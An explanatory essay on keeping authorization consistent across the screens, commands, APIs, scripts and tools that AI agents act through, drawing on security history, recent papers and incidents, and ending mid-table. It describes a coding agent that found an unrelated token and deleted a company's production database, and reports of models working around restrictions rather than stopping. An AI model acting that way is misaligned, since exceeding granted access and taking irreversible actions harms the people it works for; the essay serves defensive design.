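# Consistent authorization across every interface an AI agent can act through

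## What consistent authorization means, and the argument for a single check

Authorization is the decision whether a given party may perform a given action on a given resource. It is consistent when the decision does not depend on which interface the party uses. The subject has drawn new attention because of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. An agent can often get the same result through a graphical interface, a typed command or a request to a web service. If developers put a permission check on only one of these, an agent that is refused there can still perform the action through the others.

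The usual proposal is to send every way of performing an action through one policy check. Security researchers worked out the reasoning for shared computers in the 1970s, and several research groups returned to it for agents in 2026. Standards bodies have also started to look at the area. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cybersecurity center builds reference designs for industry.

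### Agents, harnesses and interfaces

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software that gives it context, carries out its tool requests and applies permission settings. The harness returns the result of each request to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a coding agent, shows where permission settings enter this cycle. In manual mode, the user approves file edits and shell commands. A looser mode allows file edits and common filesystem commands without approval but still asks before running other commands. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

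Agents act through six main kinds of interface. On a graphical screen, the agent operates windows and buttons with clicks and keystrokes. On a command line, it types instructions to the operating system or to a particular program. An API (application programming interface) is a set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. A script is a small program, which the agent may have written itself, that can bundle many commands or API requests into one run. A tool protocol, commonly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), gives agents a standard way to discover and call functions that other software offers. A chat assistant built into another product accepts requests in ordinary language and carries them out using the assistant's own access.

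One agent often has several of these interfaces at once. Claude Code can run any command its user could run in a terminal, including scripts, and can also connect to MCP servers and a browser. The supply of tools is also growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on the world instead of only reading from it.

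This variety makes a gap in the checks matter more. A person who meets a refusal in a sharing dialog may well stop there, and may not know that a command does the same thing. An agent can try the command next without any bad intention, because a capable assistant responds to most obstacles by trying another way. Bad intentions can also come from outside through prompt injection, in which text the agent reads steers it into actions its user did not ask for.

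Authorization, the decision to allow or deny a request, is easy to confuse with authentication and enforcement. Authentication establishes who a party is, for instance by a password or a signed token. Enforcement holds a request until the authorization decision is made and blocks it if the decision is no. Engineers often assign deciding and enforcing to separate components, called the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point.

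The language model is neither of these components. Surapani and colleagues insist that a model only proposes an action when it chooses to call a tool, and that something else has to decide whether to authorize the action and enforce that decision. They therefore don't count a system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to the model, as an enforcement point. They grant that training models to follow such instructions reduces the number of unauthorized proposals. But a model complies only with some probability, nobody can formally verify its compliance against every hostile input, and its compliance leaves no record of a policy decision for an auditor to examine.

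### One repository, five routes

Suppose an employee asks an agent to give a contractor read access to a code repository, and company policy requires the repository owner's agreement. A route is one concrete way of reaching an action. The agent has five routes to granting this access, but the developers built a check for the owner's agreement into only one of them.

| Route | What the agent does | Login required | Owner's agreement required |
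|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Fills in the repository's sharing dialog | Yes | Yes |
| Command | Runs a sharing command in a terminal | Yes | No |
| API | Sends the hosting service a request to add a reader | Yes | No |
| Script | Runs a program that adds people to repositories | Yes | No |
| MCP tool | Calls a tool for managing access | Yes | No |

Each route adds a line to the database that stores permissions. That database is the sink, the component where the effect becomes real. The effect here is that the contractor can now read the code. Afterwards, no one can tell from the contractor's access which route the agent used. The agent has a valid login on all five routes, and on four of them it needs nothing else.

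The example adapts one from *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), in which a guarded graphical dialog and an unguarded command both change the same stored permissions. The harness is unlikely to close this gap by itself. Settings like Claude Code's apply to kinds of tools and particular commands, and a user asked to approve a sharing command sees the command but not whether the repository's owner has agreed. An unauthorized change is not easy to undo either, because Claude Code can undo file edits, but Anthropic warns that it cannot roll back actions on remote systems such as databases and APIs.

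### What counts as consistent

Authorization is consistent if any two requests with the same effect, made for the same party in the same state of the system, get the same decision. In symbols, let E(r, a, s) be the effect of action a by route r in state s, and let D(r, a, p, s) be the decision on that action when the agent requests it for party p. Then for all routes r₁ and r₂ and all actions a₁ and a₂ available on them:

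if E(r₁, a₁, s) = E(r₂, a₂, s), then D(r₁, a₁, p, s) = D(r₂, a₂, p, s).

Zhu and Wang call this property matched-decision invariance and build a commit protocol around it. They credit an earlier framework, CONTINUITY, with much of the conceptual groundwork. To secure this invariance, they give the function that returns "allow" or "deny" a description of the effect and the current state, but never the name of the interface, so that name cannot affect the decision.

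The check then depends on the description, which they call a canonical effect. This is a standard account of what an action does, and software translates requests from every interface into it before applying the policy. Their version has ten fields, for the principal (the party whose authority is in use), the operation, the resource, the recipient, the fields affected, the quantity, the purpose, the class of data, the piece of state the effect depends on, and the sink. In the repository example, the principal is the employee, the operation is a grant of read access, the resource is the repository, the recipient is the contractor, and the sink is the permission database. Every field must hold a value, even if that value is explicitly neutral, so that a missing detail leads to a rejection rather than a guess.

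The definition includes the words "in the same state" because permissions change. If the owner agrees at noon, a refusal on the screen at 11:50 and an approval on the command line at 12:10 are consistent. Effects also depend on state, so Zhu and Wang treat two actions as matched only at a given state. A command and a dialog that do the same thing today may have different effects tomorrow if somebody changes a default. If the command then gave the contractor write access by default, its effect would differ from the dialog's, and a different decision about it would still be consistent.

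A route with no check doesn't quite fit this definition, because no component on it makes a decision. A missing check is best treated as "allow", since the effect goes ahead. The four open routes in the example then differ from the screen only when the owner has not agreed. When the owner has agreed, all five give the same result, so a tester who tried only that ordinary case would find nothing wrong.

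A company could consistently apply a bad rule on all five routes, such as one that let every contractor read every repository or one that refused everybody. It could even make the example consistent by deleting the question about the owner from the dialog, which would leave the code worse protected than before. The case for consistent authorization therefore assumes a policy that somebody has good reason to want. Consistency ensures that this policy, rather than incidental differences between interfaces, determines what the agent can do.

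A shared login does not make authorization consistent either. All five routes in the table authenticate the same account, but the gap remains. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for the specific request it is making. Token permissions are usually coarse. A permission to send email, for example, does not list the allowed recipients. MCP has its own authorization specification, but Zhu and Wang observe that it governs access at the level of web requests and does not define when a tool call and a click in a dialog have the same effect.

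### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The classic statement of the idea that every access should pass a check comes from work for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for a panel of specialists, instead addresses the threat from a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run arbitrary programs. An agent with a valid login and a terminal can do much the same things, whatever its intentions, so the analysis applies readily to agents.

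The panel proposed a "reference monitor". Whenever a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do with it. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson required that any mechanism implementing the idea be tamper-proof, always be invoked, and be small enough that testers can be sure their analysis and tests are complete.

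The second requirement also affects any programs that a system exempts from the check. Anderson argued that those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. In the repository example, the code behind the command writes to the permission database without checking the owner. By Anderson's reasoning, that code is security code, whether or not its developers thought of it that way, and somebody ought to inspect it as such.

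Anderson illustrated the requirements with a system that failed them, the HIS 635 computer running the operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call on the supervisor for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself counted as the checking mechanism, the system and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson also made clear that the concept assumes the system has identified its users, somebody protects the equipment and communication lines, and the hardware works.

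Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls the requirement that the check always run "complete mediation", and states it in the form security engineers still cite: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The requirement covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it demands a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. The paper also advises scepticism towards designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

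Two of their other points bear on the repository. The first is that access should rest on permission and not on exclusion, so that the default is refusal. A mistake in such a system tends to refuse somebody who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a system that allows access by default lets in somebody who should stay out, and nobody notices in normal use. They noted that stray access paths in general come to light only through deliberate inspection, because ordinary use does not include attempts to exercise them. The second point is that finding out whether a person can reach a file also requires asking whether that person may alter the file's permissions, and then who may alter the rule about who may alter them. The agent in the example is editing the record of who may read the repository, and that record needs protection at least as much as the code does.

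Recent work on agents has adopted both sources with little change. *PACE* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, cites them together for the requirement that every security-relevant access pass through a tamper-resistant and analysable mechanism. Its own mechanism can allow or deny a request, and can also rewrite or remove parts of it before letting it proceed.

### The condition on paths

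When an agent can act through several interfaces, complete mediation can be stated as a condition on a graph. The nodes are system components, and the arrows show which components can pass requests to which others. Requests start at entries, where an agent can submit them, and end at sinks. Every path from an entry to a sink must contain an enforcement point. Zhu and Wang write this as V(π) ∩ Cut ≠ ∅ for every path π on every registered route, where V(π) is the set of components on the path and Cut is the set of enforcement points. One can test the condition by deleting all the enforcement points from the graph and checking whether any entry still connects to a sink.

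The repository fails this test because deleting the check in the sharing dialog cuts one route to the permission database and leaves the other four intact. The company could satisfy the condition either by building the same check into the command, the API, the script and the MCP tool, or by putting one check directly in front of the database, where all five routes meet.

Zhu and Wang's condition covers only registered routes, and the register may be wrong. They list the claim that it matches the real system as a separate assumption, so that nobody mistakes a proof about an incomplete graph for a proof about the deployment. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from the effect instead. It defines a system as closed for an action if every available path that can produce an equivalent effect either goes through that action's authorization procedure or is denied outright.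 Denying a path is useful in practice because a blocked path requires no translation and no policy. A company that doesn't need the script in the example can switch it off.

Li and colleagues also tried to show that the condition holds in a working system, which turns an agent's written instructions into requirements that software can check. They ran 1,628 tests on the surfaces they hoped to control and found 11 violations. All 220 attempts at direct access went through the check. The violations occurred on indirect routes: 4 in 132 tests of subprocesses (programs started by other programs), 3 in 264 tests of how the system handled file paths, 2 in 176 tests of alternate paths and 2 in 176 tests of fallback paths. Fewer than one percent of the tests failed, but the condition covers every path to a given effect, so a single open path breaks it. The researchers therefore withdrew their claim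 of control over the affected paths and surfaces. Of the 250 mandatory requirements in their main benchmark, 110 qualified for a check that could stop the action in advance. For the other 140, the system examined the result afterwards, in isolation. The guarantee for the 110 still depends on the graph being complete, the trusted components being sound and the researchers having judged correctly which effects are equivalent.

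The failure is common enough in ordinary software to have its own entries in MITRE's public catalogue of weaknesses. *CWE-638*, "Not Using Complete Mediation", covers products that do not check access every time somebody uses a resource. Its example is a website whose developer puts the check in the page visitors are meant to open but not in the library file behind it, which a visitor can request directly. *CWE-424*, "Improper Protection of Alternate Path", is a narrower entry under CWE-638 for products that do not sufficiently protect every path to a restricted function. Its example is a document-sharing tool that left hidden folders out of its listings but still served the files inside them to anyone who requested them by address. OWASP, a web security foundation, includes CWE-424 under broken access control in its Top Ten list for 2025.

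The entry on missing mediation in general recommends identifying all code paths and, if possible, building a single interface that performs the access checks, while the entry on unprotected alternate paths recommends deploying several layers of protection. These recommendations are compatible only if the word "single" is read carefully.

### The argument and its premises

The case for sending every route through one check can be written as an argument with five premises.

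Premise 1: The people responsible for the system know all the routes to the effect, and the check covers each of them.

Premise 2: The check recognises the same action as the same, whichever interface it comes from.

Premise 3: The request carries the authority of the right party.

Premise 4: The decision still holds when the effect occurs.

Premise 5: Nothing can skip or tamper with the check itself.

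Therefore, if the policy forbids an effect, the agent cannot bring it about by any route, and requests with the same effect, party and state get the same decision.

The argument is valid, or nearly so, and nobody in this literature disputes its logic, but it is unclear how often real systems meet its premises. In the repository example, any of them could fail on its own. Someone wrote the script years ago and has since left the company, so the script is on no list (premise 1). The translation of the command drops the detail that distinguishes read access from write access, so the policy approves a different action from the one that runs (premise 2). The agent runs under an administrator's account while working for an employee who could not share the repository personally (premise 3). Security researchers call a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it a confused deputy.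 The owner withdraws consent after the check but before the database changes (premise 4). The enforcement point lets requests through whenever the decision service doesn't respond, and the agent makes its request during an outage (premise 5).

The second, third and fourth premises make the decision itself uniform and appropriate, while the first and fifth ensure that a request is checked at all. Zhu and Wang's mathematics, which rests on nine assumptions that overlap heavily with these five premises, shows the difference. Their theorem that matched requests get equal decisions covers only routes on the register, so it does not assume that the register is complete. A company could therefore prove that its policy gives identical decisions on every interface it has listed, and still have an agent sharing repositories through a script that bypasses the policy. Their theorem about confining the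 agent's effects as a whole does require a complete register. They add that a theorem does not apply to a deployment that cannot establish one of the assumptions it depends on.

One check is preferable to five good copies because it is easier to maintain. Zhu and Wang's model deployment has 12 families of effects and five interfaces, which makes 60 routes, and under separate checks a change in the rule about owners would have to reach every copy that applies it. A new interface would also be unguarded until somebody added the check, whereas a single check in front of the database would cover it from the start. MITRE describes the same problem with input validation in web applications, where developers who validate input separately in each part of a complex program often miss a parameter or a cookie, and a frequent solution is to centralise the validation.

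The 1975 paper that describes complete mediation also provides a respectable argument against a single check. In it, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise any mechanism that all users share and depend on, because a mistake in it harms everyone and because it has to satisfy everyone. One check for five interfaces is such a mechanism. An error in its rule affects all five, and if it refuses all requests while it is out of order, all sharing of repositories stops. Zhu and Wang openly accept this drawback and exclude availability from their security goals. The trade-off seems good for granting access to source code, since a delay does little harm and a wrong grant may do a great deal. It is less clearly good for an action that somebody urgently needs. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised keeping protection mechanisms small, which lessens the worry somewhat because a small check is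 easier to get right.

### One policy, one decision point, one enforcement point

A "single" check can mean one policy, one decision point or one enforcement point. One policy means that the same rules apply on every route, wherever the software that applies them runs. One decision point means that one component decides every request. One enforcement point means that every request is held at the same place until the decision is made. A company that installs a copy of the same rules in each of its five interfaces has one policy, five decision points and five enforcement points. If the five interfaces call a central service instead, there is one decision point but still five enforcement points, and a request can go unchecked at any of them if a developer forgets to add the call. A check inside the permission database would be single in all three senses.

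The argument from the five premises requires only the first sense, together with enforcement points on every path to an effect. For consistency, a policy chokepoint is therefore one enforcement point, or several under one policy, placed so that every path crosses at least one. Anderson also allowed for more than one, recommending that the security functions be gathered in "one or a few program modules". Several decision points can work if they use the same version of the rules and the same state. A central decision point removes most of the work of keeping them synchronized.

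*Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents, starts from the first sense. It requires every action to cross one boundary and be represented in one standard form, but it allows many physical layouts and claims that the guarantees are identical in all of them. That claim is less convincing for the simplest layout, where the agent and the component that governs it share a trust domain and typically run in the same process or on the same machine. The rules may well be the same as in a distributed installation, but an agent that can run arbitrary commands on a machine is better placed to interfere with a governor on that machine than with one elsewhere, so the fifth premise is harder to secure.

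*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses the phrase "single chokepoint" more concretely, to mean a gateway between the agent and the services it calls. Direct API calls, cloud actions and MCP requests all pass through the gateway. A separate decision point determines whether to allow each request, and the gateway refuses any action it cannot log. A request that the gateway refuses never reaches the service, whatever the model writes. This protection covers only requests sent through the gateway. In the repository example, it would cover the API and the MCP tool, but it would cover a click in the sharing dialog or a command in a terminal only if the company also routed those through the gateway or blocked them. The service keeps its own authorization behind the gateway, so a request that bypasses the gateway must still pass one check instead of two.

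Extra layers of this kind are widely recommended. Surapani and colleagues favour checks at several levels, from the software next to the model down to the service that holds the resource, because the upper levels have more information about the task and the lower ones are harder to bypass. An extra layer can only add refusals, so it doesn't weaken security, but it can make authorization inconsistent if only some routes have it. The sharing dialog's owner check is a sound extra layer, but it applies to only one of the five routes.

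## Routes left out of the check

The argument's first premise can fail because a route is missing from the company's list or because a listed route lacks the check. Four failures between 2022 and 2026 show how this happens. Two involved no AI, one involved a coding agent, and one involved a chat assistant.

### How routes escape

In the repository example, the script was missing from everyone's list because its author had left the company. Staff turnover is one of the ordinary ways a system ends up with an unguarded route.

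Old interfaces often stay in service after their replacements are released. A hosting service might release a new API that requires the owner's agreement to add a reader, but keep the old one running because customers have written programs that depend on it. The old API still adds readers without that agreement. Engineers also have less reason to look at it each year, since new work goes into its successor.

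A similar problem arises because companies often run the same code in several places, such as a main website and a subdomain (a separate address under the same name). When they fix an error in that code, any copy they forget to update still has it.

Large services also consist of many smaller ones that send each other requests. Developers may put lighter checks on these internal interfaces because they assume only trusted programs can reach them. But outsiders can reach an interface if a configuration change exposes it to the internet, or if they obtain the kind of credential the trusted programs use.

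Finally, a company may add a chat assistant to its existing data, which creates a new route to every email and document the assistant can search. The existing rules were written for people opening files, so the company has to decide what the assistant may process and apply that decision everywhere it searches.

In all of these situations, the list of routes may have been correct once, but the system then changed and the list or the check was not updated. The first premise therefore has to hold continuously, which is much harder than getting it right at launch.

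### One repair, two Optus domains

In September 2022 an attacker used an API at Optus, an Australian telecommunications company, to reach the personal information of about 9.5 million current and former customers. The industry's regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, later sued, alleging that between 17 and 20 September Optus failed to protect its customers' information as the law required.

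According to the regulator's court filing, as reported in the iTnews article *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*, Optus had access controls on the API, but a code change weakened one of them so that an attacker could bypass it. Early reports had said the API required no login at all. In August 2021, about three years after the change, Optus found and fixed the error on its main website, but it missed the same error on a subdomain, where the API was unused but open to the internet.

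According to TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures*, ACMA alleges that Optus missed three chances to find the problem: during review and testing before release in 2018, when the API became reachable from the internet in 2020, and when Optus discovered the error on the main domain in 2021. The third is the most instructive for the first premise, because by August 2021 Optus understood the fault, had a working repair, and only needed to know that the same code was running somewhere else.

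The error was probably harder to find because the API was unused and had no customers to complain. Disuse also made the best repair very easy, since Optus could have closed the route by switching the API off. In its filing, ACMA criticises Optus for leaving the domain in place "despite the lack of any need for it". Optus switched the API off on 21 September 2022, after the attacker had finished.

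Optus accepts part of this account. Its interim chief executive, Michael Venter, confirmed that the attacker exploited a vulnerability caused by an old coding error. He said the company had not known about it, and that the attacker avoided detection by imitating normal customer activity and rotating through tens of thousands of internet addresses. Optus said it would defend the case, so the claim that it should have caught the error earlier remains an allegation. By the time of the filing, it had reimbursed 20,071 people for replacing identity documents. The Australian Information Commissioner later brought a separate privacy case over the same breach.

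### An old interface to Microsoft's directories

In July 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Entra ID, a service that many organisations use to manage accounts and permissions. The flaw could have affected far more organisations than the Optus breach, although nobody is known to have exploited it. Each organisation has its own directory, called a tenant, and an administrator of one tenant should have no power over another.

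*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes two weaknesses that together opened a way across that boundary. Microsoft's own services used undocumented credentials, called Actor tokens, to act on behalf of users when communicating with each other. The Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for managing the directory, did not properly check which tenant a token came from. With a token from a test tenant, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema could act as any user in another tenant, including its most powerful administrators. Mollema tested the flaw, CVE-2025-55241, only on tenants he had permission to use, but believes it would have worked on every tenant in the world, except probably those in separate national clouds.

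The old API checked the token, so this route was partly guarded, but it did not compare the tenant the token came from with the tenant the request concerned. The MCP tool in the repository example has a similar gap. A check covers a route only if it tests every condition in the policy.

Organisations that used Entra ID could do nothing about this gap. Many set Conditional Access policies, which impose extra requirements on sign-ins, but those policies did not apply to Actor tokens. Administrators could not have listed the route either, because Microsoft had not documented the tokens. A company that relies on outside services therefore depends on its suppliers' lists of routes as well as its own.

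The old API was also poorly monitored. Microsoft kept no log when it issued an Actor token, and the API kept no log of what anyone read through it. Its successor, Microsoft Graph, does log reads, according to Techzine's *Dutch hacker*. Changes to a directory usually left a record, but most administrators would have attributed them to a legitimate colleague. Microsoft told Mollema that its internal telemetry showed no abuse. That is some reassurance, but customers could not confirm it because their own logs would include changes but not reads.

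Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a worldwide fix on 17 July. On 6 August it also stopped customers' applications from obtaining Actor tokens for the old API. The first change added the missing comparison and the second blocked access to the tokens an attacker would need, so a mistake in one alone would no longer be enough for an attack. Microsoft also looked for similar flaws elsewhere. It says it is removing these old practices, but Mollema complains that it has not disclosed how many services still use the tokens, so outsiders cannot judge how many comparable routes remain.

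### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database from the cloud provider Railway.

The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a Railway API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway's API, which took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains from the command line and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

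Railway's dashboard had protection that this API lacked. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the company's side and confirms the difference. A user who deleted a volume in the dashboard had to confirm the deletion and then had 48 hours to undo it. The API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. The command line's behavior is less clear. The post includes it among the interfaces that make destructive actions hard to perform by accident, but does not describe a particular delay or prompt. It also compares how the API treated the agent's request to how it would treat a command-line request, which suggests that the command line may have had less protection than the dashboard.

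Railway's API carried out authenticated requests without asking for confirmation because programs that build and deploy software relied on it to do so. A confirmation dialog is useless to such a program, and Railway seems to have thought of its safeguards mainly as protection against people's accidental mistakes. But an agent can misunderstand a task as a person might, and then act on the misunderstanding through an interface that Railway designed for predictable programs.

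The token had permission to delete the volume, and the dashboard would also have let an authorized user delete it, so this was not quite a failure of authorization under the definition. A confirmation step or a delay is also a different kind of control from a refusal. But a user could have cancelled a deletion made in the dashboard, while the deletion made with the token was final. The case therefore does test the first premise, because Abdelwahab says Railway's general philosophy is that users should be able to undo every action, and Railway had not applied that rule to the route the token used.

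Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete power over the API. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Most of these limits restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token that worked only in the staging environment might have stopped this deletion, but a token meant for managing domains in production should not be able to delete a database there either.

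The damage to PocketOS was serious but temporary. The backups visible to PocketOS disappeared with the volume, and the company had to restore a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, rental businesses had customers arriving whose bookings were no longer in the system, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. Railway also changed its API so that all deletions wait 48 hours, and it delayed the deletion of backups too.

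### Confidential email in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's work email and documents. An organisation can label an email confidential and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, an article by a Microsoft 365 specialist, shows the policy working. The specialist sent a labelled message about an invented project and then asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

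In early 2026, a code error let Copilot Chat summarise labelled messages in Sent Items and Drafts despite the policy, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. Messages in the inbox were unaffected, so an administrator who tested the policy only there would have concluded that it worked. The assistant, the label and the policy were the same in each folder, so a company that listed "Copilot" as one route would have missed the gap.

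The inbox may also have been less protected than it looked. TechRadar, in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, points out that messages in the two folders presumably included whole threads, including the incoming emails that people had replied to. If so, Copilot could refuse to summarise a confidential email in the inbox but summarise the same text from the reply.

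Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft confirmed it on 18 February and deployed a fix, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). Microsoft said in its defence that nobody saw information they did not already have permission to see. That makes the failure much less serious than the Optus breach, in which a stranger obtained the data. Intelligibberish objects that this misses why organisations use the labels, which seems right. They had decided that Copilot should not process certain text, whoever was asking. An employee may be allowed to read an email but not to pass it to an assistant, whose summary could easily end up in an unlabelled document.

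The inconsistency was between the folders. Letting employees open these emails while forbidding Copilot to process them would have been consistent, because the two actions have different effects.

### Whether agents make an omitted route more dangerous

Omitted routes were dangerous long before language models could use a terminal, and the largest of these failures did not involve an agent. A person broke into Optus and exposed 9.5 million people's information; PocketOS's loss was small by comparison. Another person found the flaw in Entra ID while preparing conference talks.

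Agents make it more likely that such a route will be used without malicious intent. The Optus attacker wanted the data and tried to avoid detection, but nobody involved in the PocketOS deletion wanted the database gone. The agent was doing an ordinary task, met an obstacle and found a credential that gave it another route. Most employees in that position would not search unrelated files for a token, and many would not know how to write the request. An obscure route is partly protected because it is inconvenient to use, but it has much less protection against an agent that can read files and write requests quickly.

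There is also evidence of this behaviour beyond a single incident. In most of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not give the number of incidents or the share of runs they made up, so the finding does not show how its models usually behave.

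Even a small tendency could matter because organisations run agents so often. If an agent has probability q of using an open route in any one run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a gap in the authorization check on each run. If the runs were independent, the chance of finding it at least once in 5,000 runs would be about 99.3 percent. These numbers are invented, and real runs are not independent, since the same model tends to make similar choices on similar tasks. But an agent need not be more reckless than an employee to be more likely to find a gap, because it may make many more attempts.

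Once an agent has found the gap, its speed makes the damage worse. Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. Railway had an obvious interest in emphasizing the agent's part, as Crane did in emphasizing Railway's. Still, nine seconds is too short for anyone to intervene, so any protection had to be in place before the request arrived.

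In the Copilot failure, the assistant searched the folders its developers had given it, but their code failed to apply the policy in two of them. The assistant was not looking for a way around any restriction, so better behaviour by the model would not reliably have prevented the failure. AI increased the risk by adding a route, rather than by finding one as it did in the PocketOS case.

Agents are still limited by what they can access. Without the token, the agent at PocketOS could not have used Railway's API to delete the volume, however persistent it was. Railway's newer MCP server keeps long-lived tokens off the user's machine and offers agents only a fixed set of tools. The fixed set restricts what an agent can do through the MCP server, but an agent that also has a terminal and finds an old token can still call the API directly. Abdelwahab's conclusion that this design prevents an agent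 from going rogue is therefore too strong.

### Listing routes and listing sinks

One objection to the first premise is that nobody can list every route in a large system. Optus did not know about a second copy of its own faulty code, and Microsoft's customers could not have known about Actor tokens. Scanning and testing can improve a list, but they cannot show that it is complete.

Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Zhu and Wang's model deployment has 60 routes. If a company has a 99 percent chance of covering each one, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it covers all 60, as the premise requires, is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. In practice, mistakes are often related, which can raise or lower that chance. At Optus, one coding error weakened two domains, and the repair fixed only one of them.

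The usual reply is that a company can begin with the sinks instead of the routes, because sinks are fewer and easier to list. Those 60 routes lead to only 12 families of effects. If each family had one sink, the same 99 percent chance of covering each one would give the company about an 89 percent chance of covering all 12.

The PocketOS case fits this reply. Railway changed what happens when a deletion request reaches its API, rather than trying to recognise agents or predict how one might obtain a token. Any agent, script or person, known to Railway or not, now gets the same 48 hours when making that request.

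A list of sinks would also have been useful to Optus, though perhaps not as the place for the check. The company presumably knew which databases held its customers' identity details, and checking which programs could read them would have given it a good chance of finding the unused API. Putting the whole check in such a database is harder, because the database often receives only the account of the program making the request, not the identity of the customer using it. The tenant check missing from the Azure AD Graph API raises the same difficulty. A check inside the directory could have protected both the old API and the new one, but only if it received trustworthy information about where each request came from.

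The reply is weakest for disclosure. A permission usually has one authoritative record, so a company can guard the place where it changes. But the text of one confidential email may be in an inbox, a sent folder, a draft, a backup and a search index. Reading any of these copies discloses it, so the list of sinks can grow almost as long as the list of routes. The Copilot failure involved only two folders, but even there an email reply might have contained the text that the policy protected in the inbox.

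A company can depend less on both lists if each sink refuses, by default, every request that does not come through an approved enforcement point. This extends Saltzer and Schroeder's default of refusal to programs as well as people. The company then needs to list only the routes it wants to keep. A forgotten script fails when it tries to change the repository's permissions, and anyone who still needs it will report the problem.

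Those complaints are the main drawback. According to the regulator, blocking the unused API at Optus would have inconvenienced nobody. But Railway's customers had automated systems that relied on the old behaviour of its API, and a provider that suddenly refused every unfamiliar request could break a lot of legitimate work. This is one good reason old interfaces survive, but it justifies a migration period better than leaving the old interface without the new check.

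The first premise is therefore more plausible if revised. The people responsible must know every sink, and each sink must refuse any request that has not passed the check. They must also control who can change that rule or reach the sink directly for maintenance, since those are routes too. A competent team could reasonably hope to meet this standard for changes to a permission database or the deletion of a volume, but it would be unwise to assume that anyone has met it for confidential text that people constantly copy, forward and quote.

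## Recognising the same action in different interfaces

An agent can ask to share a repository by typing a command or sending an API request, and the two requests may have almost no words in common. The argument's second premise is that the authorization check identifies both as the same action. Authorization can fail even if a company checks requests through every interface, because a check that misidentifies a request applies the wrong rule to it.

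### Rules about names and rules about effects

The simplest permission rules match names. Such a rule might block commands that begin with a certain word, allow only three tools on an MCP server, or refuse requests to a particular web address. An effect rule instead describes a change or a disclosure, such as adding a reader to a repository without its owner's agreement, and applies to any request that would cause it.

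Software can apply a name rule by comparing text, without any model of what the command does. An administrator can read the whole list of rules and usually predict how it will treat a request. If each name had exactly one effect and each effect had exactly one name, a name rule would work as well as an effect rule and require much less effort.

Few general-purpose interfaces meet that condition. In the running example, an agent can grant access to the repository by five routes, each with a different name, so a rule that blocks only the sharing command leaves the other four open. A single name can also cover several effects. A tool that runs database queries might look up a customer's address or delete the customer's record, depending on the query, and a rule based on the tool's name has to allow both or neither. Listing more names helps with the first problem but not the second. To separate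 effects that share a name, the rule has to consider what the arguments do, and it then becomes closer to an effect rule.

### Translating the repository request

Before a company can apply an effect rule, software has to translate each request into a canonical effect. In Zhu and Wang's design, every interface has its own translators, and each translator accepts only one kind of request. A command translator takes a registered command with its options already separated. An API translator takes a method, an endpoint and a request body. The agent cannot choose which translator handles its request.

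Suppose the agent types `share billing --with dana`, where Dana is the contractor. On another occasion, it sends an API request to add user 88 to repository 4127 as a reader. The two translators have to produce the same ten values from these different inputs.

| Field | Source for the command | Source for the API request | Shared value |
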